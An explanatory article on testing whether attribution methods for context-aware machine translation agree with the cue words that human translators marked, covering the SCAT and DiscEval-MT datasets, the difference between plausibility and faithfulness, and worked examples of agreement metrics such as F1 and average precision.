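# Testing context attributions in machine translation against the words human translators mark

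## Translation that needs context, and what it means to explain it

Context-aware machine translation uses the surrounding sentences, usually the preceding ones, to help translate a sentence. Most words do not need this context. The standard example of a word that does is English "it", because the French or German pronoun must match the grammatical gender of the noun it stands for, which may appear one or more sentences earlier.

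*Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (Yin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from film subtitles. Someone asks "Have we got her report?" and gets the answer "Yes, it's in the infirmary already." The French for "report" is "rapport", a masculine noun, so "it" has to become "il", as it does in the human translation. A translation model with access to the earlier sentences produced "elle" instead. The result is good French with the wrong meaning, because the dialogue opens with a request to look after a woman ("Dorlotez-la") and a French reader would take "elle" to mean her.

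The context is the sentences before the one being translated, either in the source language (source context) or in translation (target context). The French pronoun is a context-sensitive word because its correct form depends on the context. The cue is the word that determines that form, here "report", or "rapport". In this case it is also the pronoun's antecedent, the noun the pronoun refers to. The example comes from SCAT, a dataset whose human marks are the words that professional translators highlighted as helping them choose between two translations.

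The output alone does not show why the model produced "elle". The feminine "her" and "la" in the context may have misled it, or the context may have played no part. Attribution methods address this kind of question by scoring how much each input word contributed to a given output word. A common check is whether the high scores fall on the words that translators marked, but researchers disagree about whether passing it reveals anything about what caused the pronoun.

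### From context to pronoun

Most of the models in this research are transformers, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The original has two halves. The encoder turns the source text into a list of vectors, one per word (strictly, one per token, which may be a piece of a word). The decoder produces the translation one word at a time. At each step it combines the encoder's vectors with the words already produced and outputs a probability for every item in its vocabulary, and the next word comes from that distribution. The probability of a whole translated sentence is therefore a product of single-word predictions. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, write the context-aware version in a form that simplifies to

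$$P(y \mid x, C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, C)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $y_t$ the word at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ the words before it, and $C$ the context. Without $C$ this is an ordinary sentence-level model, which would have only "Yes, it's in the infirmary already" to go on. In the report example all the interest lies in one factor of the product, the one where "Oui" is already in place and the pronoun comes next.

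The simplest way to supply $C$ is to put it before the current sentence. Yin and colleagues put the five previous sentences before the current one in both English and French, with a special marker at the breaks. Other designs use a separate encoder for the context. The French context matters because "report" has no gender in English and a noun can have several French translations of different genders. If an earlier French sentence had used a feminine word for the report, "elle" would have been the right pronoun. In real use, the French context is the model's own earlier output, including its mistakes, though researchers often supply a human translation instead.

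Attention is the operation that carries information from one word's position to another's. For position $i$, an attention head assigns each position $j$ that it can read from a weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from the two positions and $d_k$ is their length. The softmax makes the weights sum to one. The head's output is the sum of a further set of vectors, one from each position, multiplied by these weights.

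A transformer has three kinds of attention, and the gender of "rapport" can influence the choice of pronoun through any of them. Encoder self-attention connects the source words, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from "report" before translation starts. Decoder cross-attention connects the translation to the encoder's output. When choosing the pronoun, the model can attend to the English "report", or to "it", whose vector may by then carry information about the report. Decoder self-attention connects the next word to the French words before it, including "rapport" and the masculine possessive "son". In the standard configuration, which Yin and colleagues used, the encoder and decoder each have six layers, and each attention block has eight heads. The model therefore has 144 heads, each with its own attention weights.

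Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, note that the field's focus has since shifted to large language models. These models have only a decoder, which processes source, context and translation as one sequence, so they relate all three through self-attention and have no cross-attention. Most comparisons with translators' marks, however, come from encoder-decoder models.

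### Scoring the input words

The attribution method that takes the least computation uses the attention weights directly. One picks a head, or averages over many, and reads off how much weight the pronoun's position gives to each word. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this ignores the size of the vectors being weighted, so a large weight on a small vector may have very little effect. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) observe in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* that the weights are also the same whichever output word one wants to explain. At a step where both "il" and "elle" are possible, for example, the two words share one set of weights.

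Gradient methods take the model's score for an output word, $f_w$, and compute how sensitive it is to small changes in each input word's vector, $x_i$. This sensitivity can be measured, for instance, by the length of the gradient, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_w \rVert$. A contrastive variant uses the difference between two scores, such as $f_{elle} - f_{il}$, and so addresses why the model produced "elle" rather than "il", not why it produced a pronoun at all.

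Erasure is a blunter method, which involves deleting "report", running the model again and recording how far the probability of the output word falls. The comparison is direct, but text with a word missing is unlike the model's training data, and testing each word of a long input takes many runs.

A fourth family traces information up through the layers. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) presents ALTI+, which splits the vector that an attention block produces at each position into parts, one for each position that fed into it, and scores each part by how close it lies to the whole. It then multiplies the scores along each path from an input word to the output and adds up the paths, both for the source words and for the words already translated. The tracing is needed because the layers mix words together. In a German–English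 model, ALTI attributed 41% of the encoder's final vector at a given position to the word at that position, and the rest to other words. Attention to the position of "report" in an upper layer therefore also draws on information from other words.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* that these methods can disagree about the same prediction. They fed attributions from trained translation models into the attention of a small, untrained one. Maps based on attention improved its translations far more consistently than most gradient maps did. The gains closely followed how easily another transformer could learn to reproduce each kind of map, so they do not show that attention describes the original models more accurately. Still, the differences between methods mean that a result for one may not hold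 for another.

### Contrastive tests

A wrong pronoun barely changes a translation's overall quality score. BLEU, the most widely used score, measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, so writing "elle" instead of "il" affects only one word among many. Researchers therefore use contrastive tests, which check whether a model gives the correct translation a higher probability than a copy with one word wrong.

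*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) describes such a test for English and German, built from 12,000 subtitle examples, 4,000 for each of the pronouns "er", "sie" and "es". One source sentence is "It could get tangled in your hair", and the sentence before it mentions a bat, which in German is the feminine noun "Fledermaus". The model scores the human translation, which uses "sie", and two copies that use "er" and "es" instead. It passes if it gives the "sie" version the highest probability. The equivalent for the report example is to score the human translation once with "il" and once with "elle".

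Müller and colleagues are careful to say that a pass means only that the model assigns the right version a higher probability than the wrong ones it is given. The model translates nothing in this test, and if it did, it might produce a different sentence entirely.

Passing the test also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In the training data of Müller and colleagues, "it" was aligned with "es" about 33% of the time, with "sie" 8% and with "er" 6%. A model that ignored the context and always preferred "es" would still get a third of the test right. Mohammed and Niculae make the more general point that accuracy on words that need context cannot show whether the model used the right context. Researchers use attributions to find out which context the model used, but this only helps if the attributions are good.

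### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards for a good explanation that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

Translation research tends to use "plausibility" more narrowly. Sarti and colleagues use it to mean the agreement between an attribution and the words that annotators marked, which researchers can calculate without asking anyone whether they find the attribution convincing. The two senses are close but not identical. An attribution that highlights both "son" and "rapport" should convince most French speakers, since "son" also shows that the noun is masculine, but it would lose points if the translator had marked only "rapport". The agreement scores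 in this research measure plausibility in the narrow sense.

Faithfulness is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, and they argue for treating it as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere. They interpret attribution scores as a claim that some input words mattered more than others to the model's decision, which can be tested, for example, by erasing the supposedly important words. They also insist that the test should not involve human judgement, because people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches how a model works, and if they could, they would not need the explanation.

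Suppose that an attribution for "il" in the report example gives its highest score to "rapport". One can judge its plausibility by comparing the scores with the translator's marks, without running the model again. Judging its faithfulness requires testing the model itself, and the translator's marks are not needed. For example, one could replace "report" with "letter" in the English context and "rapport" with "lettre" in the French. "Lettre" is feminine, so a model that depends on the antecedent should shift probability from "il" to "elle". This kind of experiment measures reliance, the causal dependence of an output on an input. An attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores correctly describe the model's reliance on its inputs.

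The mistranslation makes the difference easier to see. A translator who marks "rapport" is giving a reason for "il", which doesn't explain why the baseline model produced "elle". If the woman in the first sentence led the model to choose "elle", a faithful attribution would have to point at "her" or "la", and so would agree less with the translators' marks. Yin and colleagues also show the output of a second model, which they had trained to put attention on the marked words. It produced "il", with its largest attention weight on "report". That attribution is plausible, but we can't tell from this example alone whether "report" caused the model to produce "il".

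This matters to anyone who takes highlighted words as the reason for an output. A reader with no French who sees "il" with "report" highlighted would naturally conclude that the model worked out what "it" referred to, and that it will do so again when the next noun is feminine. If the model in fact produces "il" whenever the gender is unclear, that conclusion is wrong, and the highlighting has made the reader more likely to draw it. A developer looking for the cause of the "elle" could be misled in the same way. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, warn that misleading but plausible explanations can compromise trust and safety in health care, finance and law. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.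 In that situation, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

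## Which words translators mark as their reasons

An agreement score depends on the translators' marks as much as on the model, so it helps to know what the translators were doing when they marked the words and how often two of them would mark the same ones. The main collection of marks is SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations). It was the only corpus Sarti and colleagues knew of, when they needed one, that labelled both context-sensitive words and their cues.

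### How Yin and colleagues collected the marks

Yin and colleagues hired 20 freelance English–French translators on Upwork. All were native speakers of at least one of the two languages, and each received 400 examples. Each example contained an English sentence with an ambiguous word and two French translations that rendered the word differently. It also came with one of five types of context: no earlier sentences, the previous sentence in English, the previous sentence in French, both of these, or the previous five sentences in both languages.

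The translators first chose the correct French version. Then they highlighted the words that had helped them choose, and said whether they were "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" confident. They were told to mark only the most salient word when any one of several would have been enough.

Because of this last instruction, an unmarked word in SCAT may still be a good cue. In the slides for their talk, Yin and colleagues lengthen the report example so that the French context reads "On dispose de son rapport? Il est important." The pronoun "Il" is now also a cue, along with "son" and "rapport", and a translator who follows the instructions will mark only one or two of the three.

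Yin and colleagues took their pronoun examples from an existing contrastive test with 14,000 examples from film subtitles, 3,500 for each of "il", "elle", "ils" and "elles". In one example, "these big celebrities" is "ces vedettes" in French. "Vedette" is feminine whatever the star's sex, so "they" in the next sentence has to be "elles".

The translators also worked on word senses, choosing which meaning of an English word the French should express. "Nail", for example, is "clou" if it is metal and "ongle" if it is on a finger. No contrastive test for word senses offered more than one sentence of context, so Yin and colleagues generated their own. They searched the subtitles for English words with at least two common French translations, kept 201 of the 394 groups of translations they found, and made the wrong versions by swapping one French word for another from its group. In 64 of the groups,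 the French words are synonyms, such as "erreurs" and "fautes" for "mistakes". The only reason to prefer one synonym is that the French text has already used it, so Yin and colleagues kept these examples only if the word appeared in the previous five sentences.

To check quality, eight bilingual colleagues annotated the 100 examples that every translator received first. Yin and colleagues discarded a translator's submission if it had several wrong answers on examples the bilinguals had answered correctly, or if the translator had highlighted words that the bilinguals had not picked and that had little to do with the ambiguous word.

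The published dataset covers only pronouns. It has 19,372 annotations of 14,000 examples, so most examples were marked by only one translator. Twenty translators with 400 examples each would have produced 8,000 annotations, and Yin and colleagues do not say where the rest came from. About two thirds of the total (12,616) come from translators who saw five earlier sentences in each language.

### How much context the translators needed

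Yin and colleagues varied the context to measure how much of it the translators needed. The table shows the share of correct answers and, after the slash, the share of answers in which the translator was "not at all" confident.

| Earlier sentences shown | Pronouns: correct / not confident | Word senses: correct / not confident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% / 27.0% | 88.7% / 7.0% |
| One in English | 90.6% / 13.2% | 88.7% / 6.5% |
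| One in French | 93.0% / 9.2% | 87.5% / 6.7% |
| One in each language | 93.6% / 6.7% | 87.1% / 6.5% |
| Five in each language | 95.9% / 2.8% | 88.7% / 5.9% |

For pronouns, a single earlier sentence makes most of the difference. A French one helps more than an English one, and adding the English sentence to the French one brings no significant gain. (For five sentences in each language, the paper's appendix gives 97.2% instead of 95.9%, with no explanation.)

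Even without context, the translators did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the sentence itself often contains a clue. In 1,019 of the 1,709 annotations without context, the translator marked something in the French sentence being judged.

Whether translators could see the antecedent mattered more than how many sentences of context they had. The antecedent was visible in 72.4% of the examples. Translators chose correctly in 96.0% of these and 75.4% of the others, a gap of about 21 percentage points. The gap between no context and the longest context was smaller, at 17.5 points. The two effects overlap because a longer context is more likely to include the antecedent. The extra sentences probably help mainly by showing the antecedent, and a translator who has already seen it probably gains little from four more lines of dialogue.

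For word senses, by contrast, accuracy is 88.7% both with no context and with the longest context, and confidence barely changes. This is probably because the sentence itself usually makes the sense clear. In "Your charm is only exceeded by your frankness", a translator can tell from "exceeded" and "frankness" that "charm" means "charme" and not "porte-bonheur", a lucky charm. Sentences that do need context are easy to invent, such as the one that opens Yin and colleagues' talk, "We'll have to get rid of that mole", where "mole" could mean a spy or a skin blemish. Their subtitle examples seem to contain few like it.

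Yin and colleagues also offer a flaw in the data as an explanation. Some of the generated examples were misaligned, so the "earlier sentences" did not come from just before the sentence in question and could not have helped anyone. The synonym examples make this explanation harder to dismiss, because showing the previous five sentences did not raise accuracy overall, even though Yin and colleagues had selected examples where the preferred French word appeared in those sentences. The flat accuracy for word senses is therefore weaker evidence about translators than the rising accuracy for pronouns.

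Translators were often confident in wrong answers and agreed with one another on them. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a habit of choosing the masculine pronoun or the more common word sense.

### Where the marks fall

For pronouns, translators marked the antecedent most often. It received 5,150 marks, roughly a third of those that Yin and colleagues classified, and 3,853 of these are on the French antecedent. Determiners, such as "ces" and "son", come next with 1,881. Across all word classes, about 62% of the marks are in French.

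The preference for French is much stronger in the earlier sentences. Among the 12,616 annotations with five sentences in each language, 6,011 have a mark in the earlier French and only 711 in the earlier English. (The breakdown by word class is less reliable. It lists 4,056 marked proper nouns in French and 136 in English, and since names usually survive translation, the software that assigned the classes probably mislabelled many French words.)

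As with "report", the English antecedent often leaves the gender open, so it is sensible to look for the gender in the French. Sarti and colleagues reproduce an example in which a character says "I loathe that song", translated with the feminine "cette chanson". Two sentences later, the French uses the masculine "ce chant" for the same song, then returns to the feminine with "Elle me hante" ("It haunts me"). The next line, "How does it haunt you?", is translated with "elle".

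For word senses, unlike with pronouns, most of the marks (about 57%) are in English, and translators seldom marked anything outside the current sentence. Yin and colleagues suggest that people prefer to look at how the original uses an ambiguous word, whereas with pronouns they look for gender, which the English mostly lacks.

### Whether two translators mark the same words

The 100 shared examples also allowed Yin and colleagues to measure agreement. Any two translators gave the same answer 91.0% of the time for pronouns and 85.9% of the time for word senses. With two options to choose from, people who guessed at random would agree half the time. The statistic that Yin and colleagues report, Fleiss' free-marginal kappa, corrects for this. For pronouns it comes to

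$$\kappa = \frac{0.910 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.82$$

and for word senses to 0.72. Both are respectable figures.

The marks are another matter. If one translator marks the set of words $A$ and another marks $B$, their agreement is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. If one translator marks "rapport" and another marks "son" and "rapport", the result is 0.67. If one marks only "rapport" and the other only "son", it is 0, although both have noticed that the noun is masculine. Over all pairs of translators, the average was 0.52 for pronouns and 0.46 for word senses, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in each case.

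Yin and colleagues call this agreement high. It is high compared with chance, since an example with ten earlier sentences contains dozens of words and two people marking at random would rarely mark the same one. But it is a loose standard for grading models. A system that marked words exactly as one professional translator does would score about 0.52 against another professional's marks. A model that scores 0.5 therefore matches a typical translator, and the gap between 0.5 and 1 is mostly disagreement among people.

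The highest score within reach is probably somewhat above 0.52, because a model does not have to imitate any one translator. It could pick the word that translators tend to favour. Suppose, to keep things simple, that everyone marks exactly one word, and that a share $p_w$ of translators marks word $w$. Two translators chosen at random then agree with probability $\sum_w p_w^2$. A model that always picks the most popular word agrees with a random translator with probability $p_{\max}$, the largest of the shares. For any set of shares,

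$$p_{\max}^2 \le \sum_w p_w^2 \le p_{\max}$$

so if translators agree with each other 52% of the time on average, the best possible model agrees with them between 52% and about 72% of the time (0.72 being the square root of 0.52). Real translators mark varying numbers of words, which makes this a rough guide, and a measure other than F1 would have a different ceiling. Still, nobody should expect an attribution to come close to 1 on SCAT. And because most examples have only one translator's marks, a researcher usually cannot tell whether a model that missed the marked word chose a bad word or another translator's favourite.

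Two features of the study may have affected the agreement figure of 0.52. Quality control removed some translators whose marks differed from those of the bilinguals, so the figure overstates agreement if Yin and colleagues calculated it after that step. The instruction to mark only the most salient words would have lowered the figure, because translators had to choose among equally good cues and will not always have chosen the same ones.

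Annotators agree far more when the question has a definite answer. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) introduced the multilingual benchmark mGeNTE, for which annotators marked the gendered words in Italian, Spanish, German and Greek translations that a gender-neutral version would have to replace. Two annotators reached a Dice coefficient (equivalent to F1 for sets of words) of at least 0.92. Whether a word is gendered is mostly a fact about the language, but people who mark which of several words was their reason for choosing "il" are judging their own reasons, so it is not surprising that their answers vary.

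### SCAT+ and the cues in DiscEval-MT

Yin and colleagues set aside 1,000 SCAT examples for testing, but Sarti and colleagues found that they could not use the set as it was. In 38 examples, the tags around the marked words were malformed. In several others, the automatic search for "it" and "they" had matched those letters inside an unrelated word, such as "hit" in "the soccer ball hit your chest". A more serious problem for studying the use of context was that the words translators marked could be in the same sentence as the pronoun.

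Yin and colleagues' published counts suggest how common this is. Even with five earlier sentences in each language, no more than 53% of the annotations contain a mark in any earlier sentence, while 49% contain one in the current French sentence. A model could get many of these pronouns right without context, and its attributions could match the human marks just as well.

Sarti and colleagues therefore kept only the examples with well-formed tags and a marked cue in an earlier sentence, and checked them by hand. The resulting set, SCAT+, has 250 examples.

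The version of SCAT that most people will now find is also filtered. Hugging Face's *scat*, the dataset's public page on a site that hosts datasets and models, lists 6,086 examples for training, 66 for validation and 500 for testing. The original numbers were 11,471, 145 and 1,000, which add up to the 12,616 annotations with the longest context. The 500 test examples are the 250 with a cue in an earlier sentence and another 250 with a cue in the same sentence. The filtered version has little more than half of the training examples that Yin and colleagues describe, and results from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

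A pronoun may not depend on the earlier sentence even when the marked word is there. In the example displayed on Hugging Face, someone has taken two plants and given them water and sunlight. The next sentence says, in French, that the speaker paid special attention "à une pour voir si elle grandit plus" ("to one to see if it would grow more"). The description gives the earlier noun "plantes" as the cue for "elle" and classes the example as one with a cue in the preceding context. But "une" is also feminine, and only three words separate it from the pronoun. A model could therefore choose "elle" based on "une", even though a translator would naturally name "plantes" as the reason.

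Sarti and colleagues also added marks to DiscEval-MT, an older English–French test with 200 examples for pronouns and 200 for word choice. According to Hugging Face's *disc_eval_mt*, its makers wrote the examples by hand, modelling the vocabulary and style on film subtitles. Each example includes one earlier sentence as context. In "Hand me that bow", for example, "bow" is translated as "arc" if the earlier sentence is a question about shooting something, and as "ruban" if it is an offer to help with the wrapping.

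Two annotators who knew both languages well marked the cues separately, and their marks overlapped by 97% for pronouns and 90% for word choice. Sarti and colleagues attribute this high agreement to the simplicity of the examples, which often contain only one word that anyone could mark. Percentage overlap and F1 are different measures, but the gap between these results and SCAT's is too large for that difference to explain.

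A good attribution could therefore score close to perfect on DiscEval-MT, where 0.5 would be poor. On examples from SCAT, 0.5 may be as good as a translator's score. The hand-checking may have made the marks in SCAT+ more consistent than those in the full dataset, but Sarti and colleagues give no agreement figure for SCAT+ and note that its examples often contain several cues for the same pronoun.

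### Other languages and other kinds of ambiguity

SCAT, SCAT+ and DiscEval-MT are English-to-French datasets of film subtitles or imitations of them. Subtitles are short lines of dialogue, in which a pronoun's antecedent is rarely far away. SCAT and SCAT+ cover only the gender of pronouns, so annotators left other cues unmarked, including those that decide between "tu" and "vous".

Conclusions about which words matter may not hold for languages that work differently. Italian, for instance, usually omits the subject pronoun, so there may be no equivalent of the French "il" or "elle" to explain. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) explain in *ConGA* that annotators then have to look for gender in adjectives and participles.

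*ConGA* is a scheme for labelling gender word by word in English sentences and their Italian translations. In English, annotators label a reference to a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. In Italian they label only words whose form shows gender, and numbers link the words that refer to the same person. The labels do not record what indicated the gender. In one example, "we" is labelled feminine because the sentence begins with "Women", but nothing marks "Women" as the cue.

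Several other resources cover more languages or more phenomena, but they also label only the word whose translation is at issue, not the reason for the translation. MT-GenEval, described on Hugging Face, annotates gendered words in translations from English into eight languages and includes the preceding context. *When Does Translation Require Context?*, by Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, presents programs that automatically find context-dependent phenomena in any dataset. The DELA corpus, used in *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025), annotates context-related problems in 60 documents in English and Brazilian Portuguese. Its 3,700 sentences come from news, literature, legislation, medicine and other fields. Researchers can use such data to check whether a model translates the difficult words correctly. To test an attribution, they would still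 have to add the cues by hand or with software that links pronouns to their antecedents.

*What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) uses human marks to study a related question, how a model chooses between masculine and feminine forms in German. Its 60 English sentences each mention a person whose gender is unknown, as in "For someone who is normally a business writer, that is very valuable." In earlier research, 20 annotators per sentence had marked any words that affected their perception of the person's gender. The study compares these marks with attributions for the model's choice.

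The marks mean something different from those in SCAT, where the noun "rapport" determines the choice between "il" and "elle". Nothing in the sentence about the writer determines a gender, so the annotators recorded their own associations. Their agreement was correspondingly modest, with a kappa of 0.364, which Hackenbuchner and colleagues describe as fair. To handle this variation, they compare the model first with all the marks and then with only the words that at least two people marked. The first comparison is lenient, because a word marked by one annotator in 20 counts as much as a word marked by all of them. The marked words are also in the same sentence as the word for the person, so the study does not test the use of earlier sentences. Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining GAND*, have since released a benchmark of natural, gender-ambiguous sentences for this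 kind of research.

Researchers can also avoid the need for human marks by building sentences in which the cue is known in advance. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, use 1,582 pairs of English sentences that are identical except for one pronoun. In one pair, a cook makes soup for the housekeeper "because he helped clean the room" or "because she helped clean the room". The pronoun must therefore determine whether the Italian, Spanish, French or German word for "housekeeper" should be masculine or feminine, so annotators don't have to mark the cue or agree on it. However, the sentences come from templates, and the cue is again in the same sentence as the word it determines.

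### Choosing is not translating

The translators who made SCAT were given two finished French sentences and did no translating themselves. They could see which word was in question and could consult a human translation of the preceding lines. They only had to decide between masculine and feminine, and the quickest way to do that is to scan the French for a gendered word.

Yin and colleagues suggest that someone who is translating might pay more attention to the English in order to understand it, whereas the translators in their study relied more on the French. The preference for French context could therefore be partly a product of the task. A translation model has to produce the whole sentence, as a person translating does. If the model gives a high score to the English "report" and the translator marked only "rapport", the disagreement may come from their different tasks rather than from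 a mistake by either.

The marks are also reports that translators gave after making their choice, so they show which words a translator would offer as a justification. The translator may have relied on other words without noticing. As an alternative, Yin and colleagues propose tracking translators' eyes while they translate, which would not require them to give reasons. This would avoid the difference between choosing a translation and producing one, but the data would need careful interpretation, because readers also linger on rare or difficult words.

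## How agreement between model scores and human marks is calculated

A translator either marks a word or leaves it unmarked, whereas an attribution gives every word a number. Researchers can reduce the comparison to one figure in several ways, and the same attribution can score very differently depending on the method. In the invented example below, ten context words have scores for their contribution to one pronoun, and an annotator has marked two of them.

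| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Marked | | | yes | | | | yes | | | |

The scores add up to 1, as attention weights do. The attribution matches the annotator's marking for word 3, but it also gives a high score to word 5, which is unmarked, and only an average score to word 7.

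### Weight on the marked words

The simplest of the three measures that Yin and colleagues used on SCAT is the dot product. If $h_i$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other, and $\alpha_i$ is the word's attention weight, then

$$h \cdot \alpha = \sum_i h_i \alpha_i$$

is the total attention on the marked words. Here it is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, twice the 0.20 that uniform attention would give. How the weight divides between the two marked words makes no difference.

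Many attribution methods produce scores that do not add up to 1. For these, one can use the share of total attribution, which Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, define for a set of words $S$ in an input $X$ as

$$\text{share}(S) = 100\% \times \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{\sum_{j \in X} a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the score of word $i$. If the ten words were the whole input, the share would be 40%, the same as the dot product. But $X$ also includes the sentence being translated. If the context as a whole received only a tenth of the attribution, the share would be 4%, even with the scores inside the context in exactly the same proportions. A low share can therefore mean that the model hardly uses the context, or that it uses the wrong part of it.

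Agreement also depends on which words count as marked. In their study of encoder-decoder models, Mohammed and Niculae count only the first occurrence of the antecedent, so a model gets no credit for attending to a later mention. They consider such cases rare, since their examples contain an average of 1.09 antecedents in German and 1.18 in French.

Yin and colleagues' second measure, the KL divergence, compares the attention with an ideal distribution $q$ that divides all the weight equally among the $k$ marked words. (Unmarked words get a tiny constant instead of zero, which has almost no effect on the result.) It is

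$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \alpha) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{\alpha_i} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\ \text{marked}} \ln\frac{1}{k\,\alpha_i}$$

and lower is better, with 0 for a perfect match. In the example,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.30} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.10} = 1.06$$

nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Uniform attention would give 1.61.

Unlike the dot product, the KL divergence penalises a model heavily for giving very little weight to any marked word. If words 3 and 7 had weights of 0.39 and 0.01, the dot product would still be 0.40, but the KL divergence would be 2.08, worse than uniform attention. This is a questionable standard for pronouns, because the masculine noun "rapport" is enough to determine the gender, and a model that uses it does not need "son" as well.

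### Probes needed

The third measure ignores the size of the weights. One sorts the words by attention and counts how many one has to check before reaching a marked one:

$$\text{probes needed} = 1 + \left|\{\,j : \alpha_j > \max_{i\ \text{marked}} \alpha_i\}\right|$$

Word 3 ranks first, so the example needs one probe, which is the best possible result. The high score of word 5 and the low score of word 7 don't affect this result.

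Yin and colleagues adapted this count from *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019), which studied models that judge whether one person or group in a text feels positively about another. Zhong and colleagues introduced it as a test of faithfulness, where the target was the word that lowered the model's confidence most when they masked it. They then used the same count to measure plausibility, this time with human-marked words as the target.

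Zhong and colleagues counted the probes needed to reach a marked word only on a dataset where annotators marked fewer than two words on average. On another dataset, where annotators marked more than four on average, they asked crowd workers to compare the attention maps instead. The more words an annotator marks, the easier it is to reach one of them in a few probes.

The formula also needs a rule for ties. It counts only words with strictly higher weights, so completely uniform attention would get a perfect score of one probe. Yin and colleagues report 12.6 probes for uniform attention, so they must have treated ties differently.

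### F1 and the choice of cut-off

Sarti and colleagues use two measures that they credit to *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). This benchmark contains seven English datasets, including film reviews, fact-checking and articles about medical trials, in which people marked the passages that supported each answer. DeYoung and colleagues proposed F1 for models that select words outright and the area under the precision-recall curve for models that score every word. They did not claim these were the best possible measures.

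F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the proportion of selected words that are marked, and recall, the proportion of marked words that are selected. It is equivalent to the formula Yin and colleagues used to measure overlap between pairs of translators. Attributions only give words scores, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off to determine which words count as selected.

In their main evaluation, Sarti and colleagues select words that score more than one standard deviation above the mean for the example. The ten scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so the cut-off is 0.19 and words 3 and 5 are selected. Two words in the example are marked, and only one of them is selected, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

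Sarti and colleagues report macro F1, which averages F1 on the cue words with F1 on all the other words. Of the eight words below the cut-off, seven are unmarked, so F1 on non-cues is 0.88 and macro F1 is 0.69. In a context of 100 words with two marked, an attribution that selected one marked word and one unmarked word would have a macro F1 of 0.74, and one that selected nothing would have 0.49. The figure of 0.52 for agreement between SCAT translators is for marked words only, and macro F1 would be higher for the same agreement.

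Changing the cut-off changes the result considerably, although the scores stay the same:

| Cut-off | Words selected | F1 on cues | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 3, 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Top three words | 3, 5, 7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Top four words, earliest first in a tie | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

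Sarti and colleagues use the two-standard-deviation rule when they apply their method to translations without human marks, where they want only the most prominent words.

A common alternative is to select the $K$ highest-scoring words, where $K$ is the average number that people marked in the dataset. DeYoung and colleagues introduced this rule for tests that erase the selected words, and later researchers adopted it for F1. The toolkit *ferret* (2022) uses this rule, as does *Learning to Explain* (2026). In *Learning to Explain*, $K$ ranges from 3 to 15 across three datasets, and the earlier word is selected when scores tie. The rule selects about as many words as a person would, but it uses the human marks to set the cut-off and selects $K$ words even when only one has a high score.

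### The area under the precision-recall curve

One can avoid choosing a cut-off by trying them all. As the cut-off falls, recall rises, while precision goes up or down depending on whether the next word is marked. Average precision summarises the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_m P_m\,(R_m - R_{m-1})$$

where $P_m$ is the precision at the $m$th cut-off and $R_m$ the recall. In the example, word 3 brings recall to one half with a precision of 1. Word 5 adds no recall. Word 7 completes the recall with a precision of two thirds, so the result is

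$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.83$$

The same attribution has an F1 of 0.50 at the one-standard-deviation cut-off. The difference is mainly due to word 7, which ranks third but falls below the cut-off.

Some software, such as ferret, calculates the area by joining the points of the curve with straight lines. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, this gives a different result, which can be too optimistic. It would change 0.83 only slightly, to 0.79, but an attribution that gave all ten words the same score would get 0.60 instead of 0.20. Two published areas are comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

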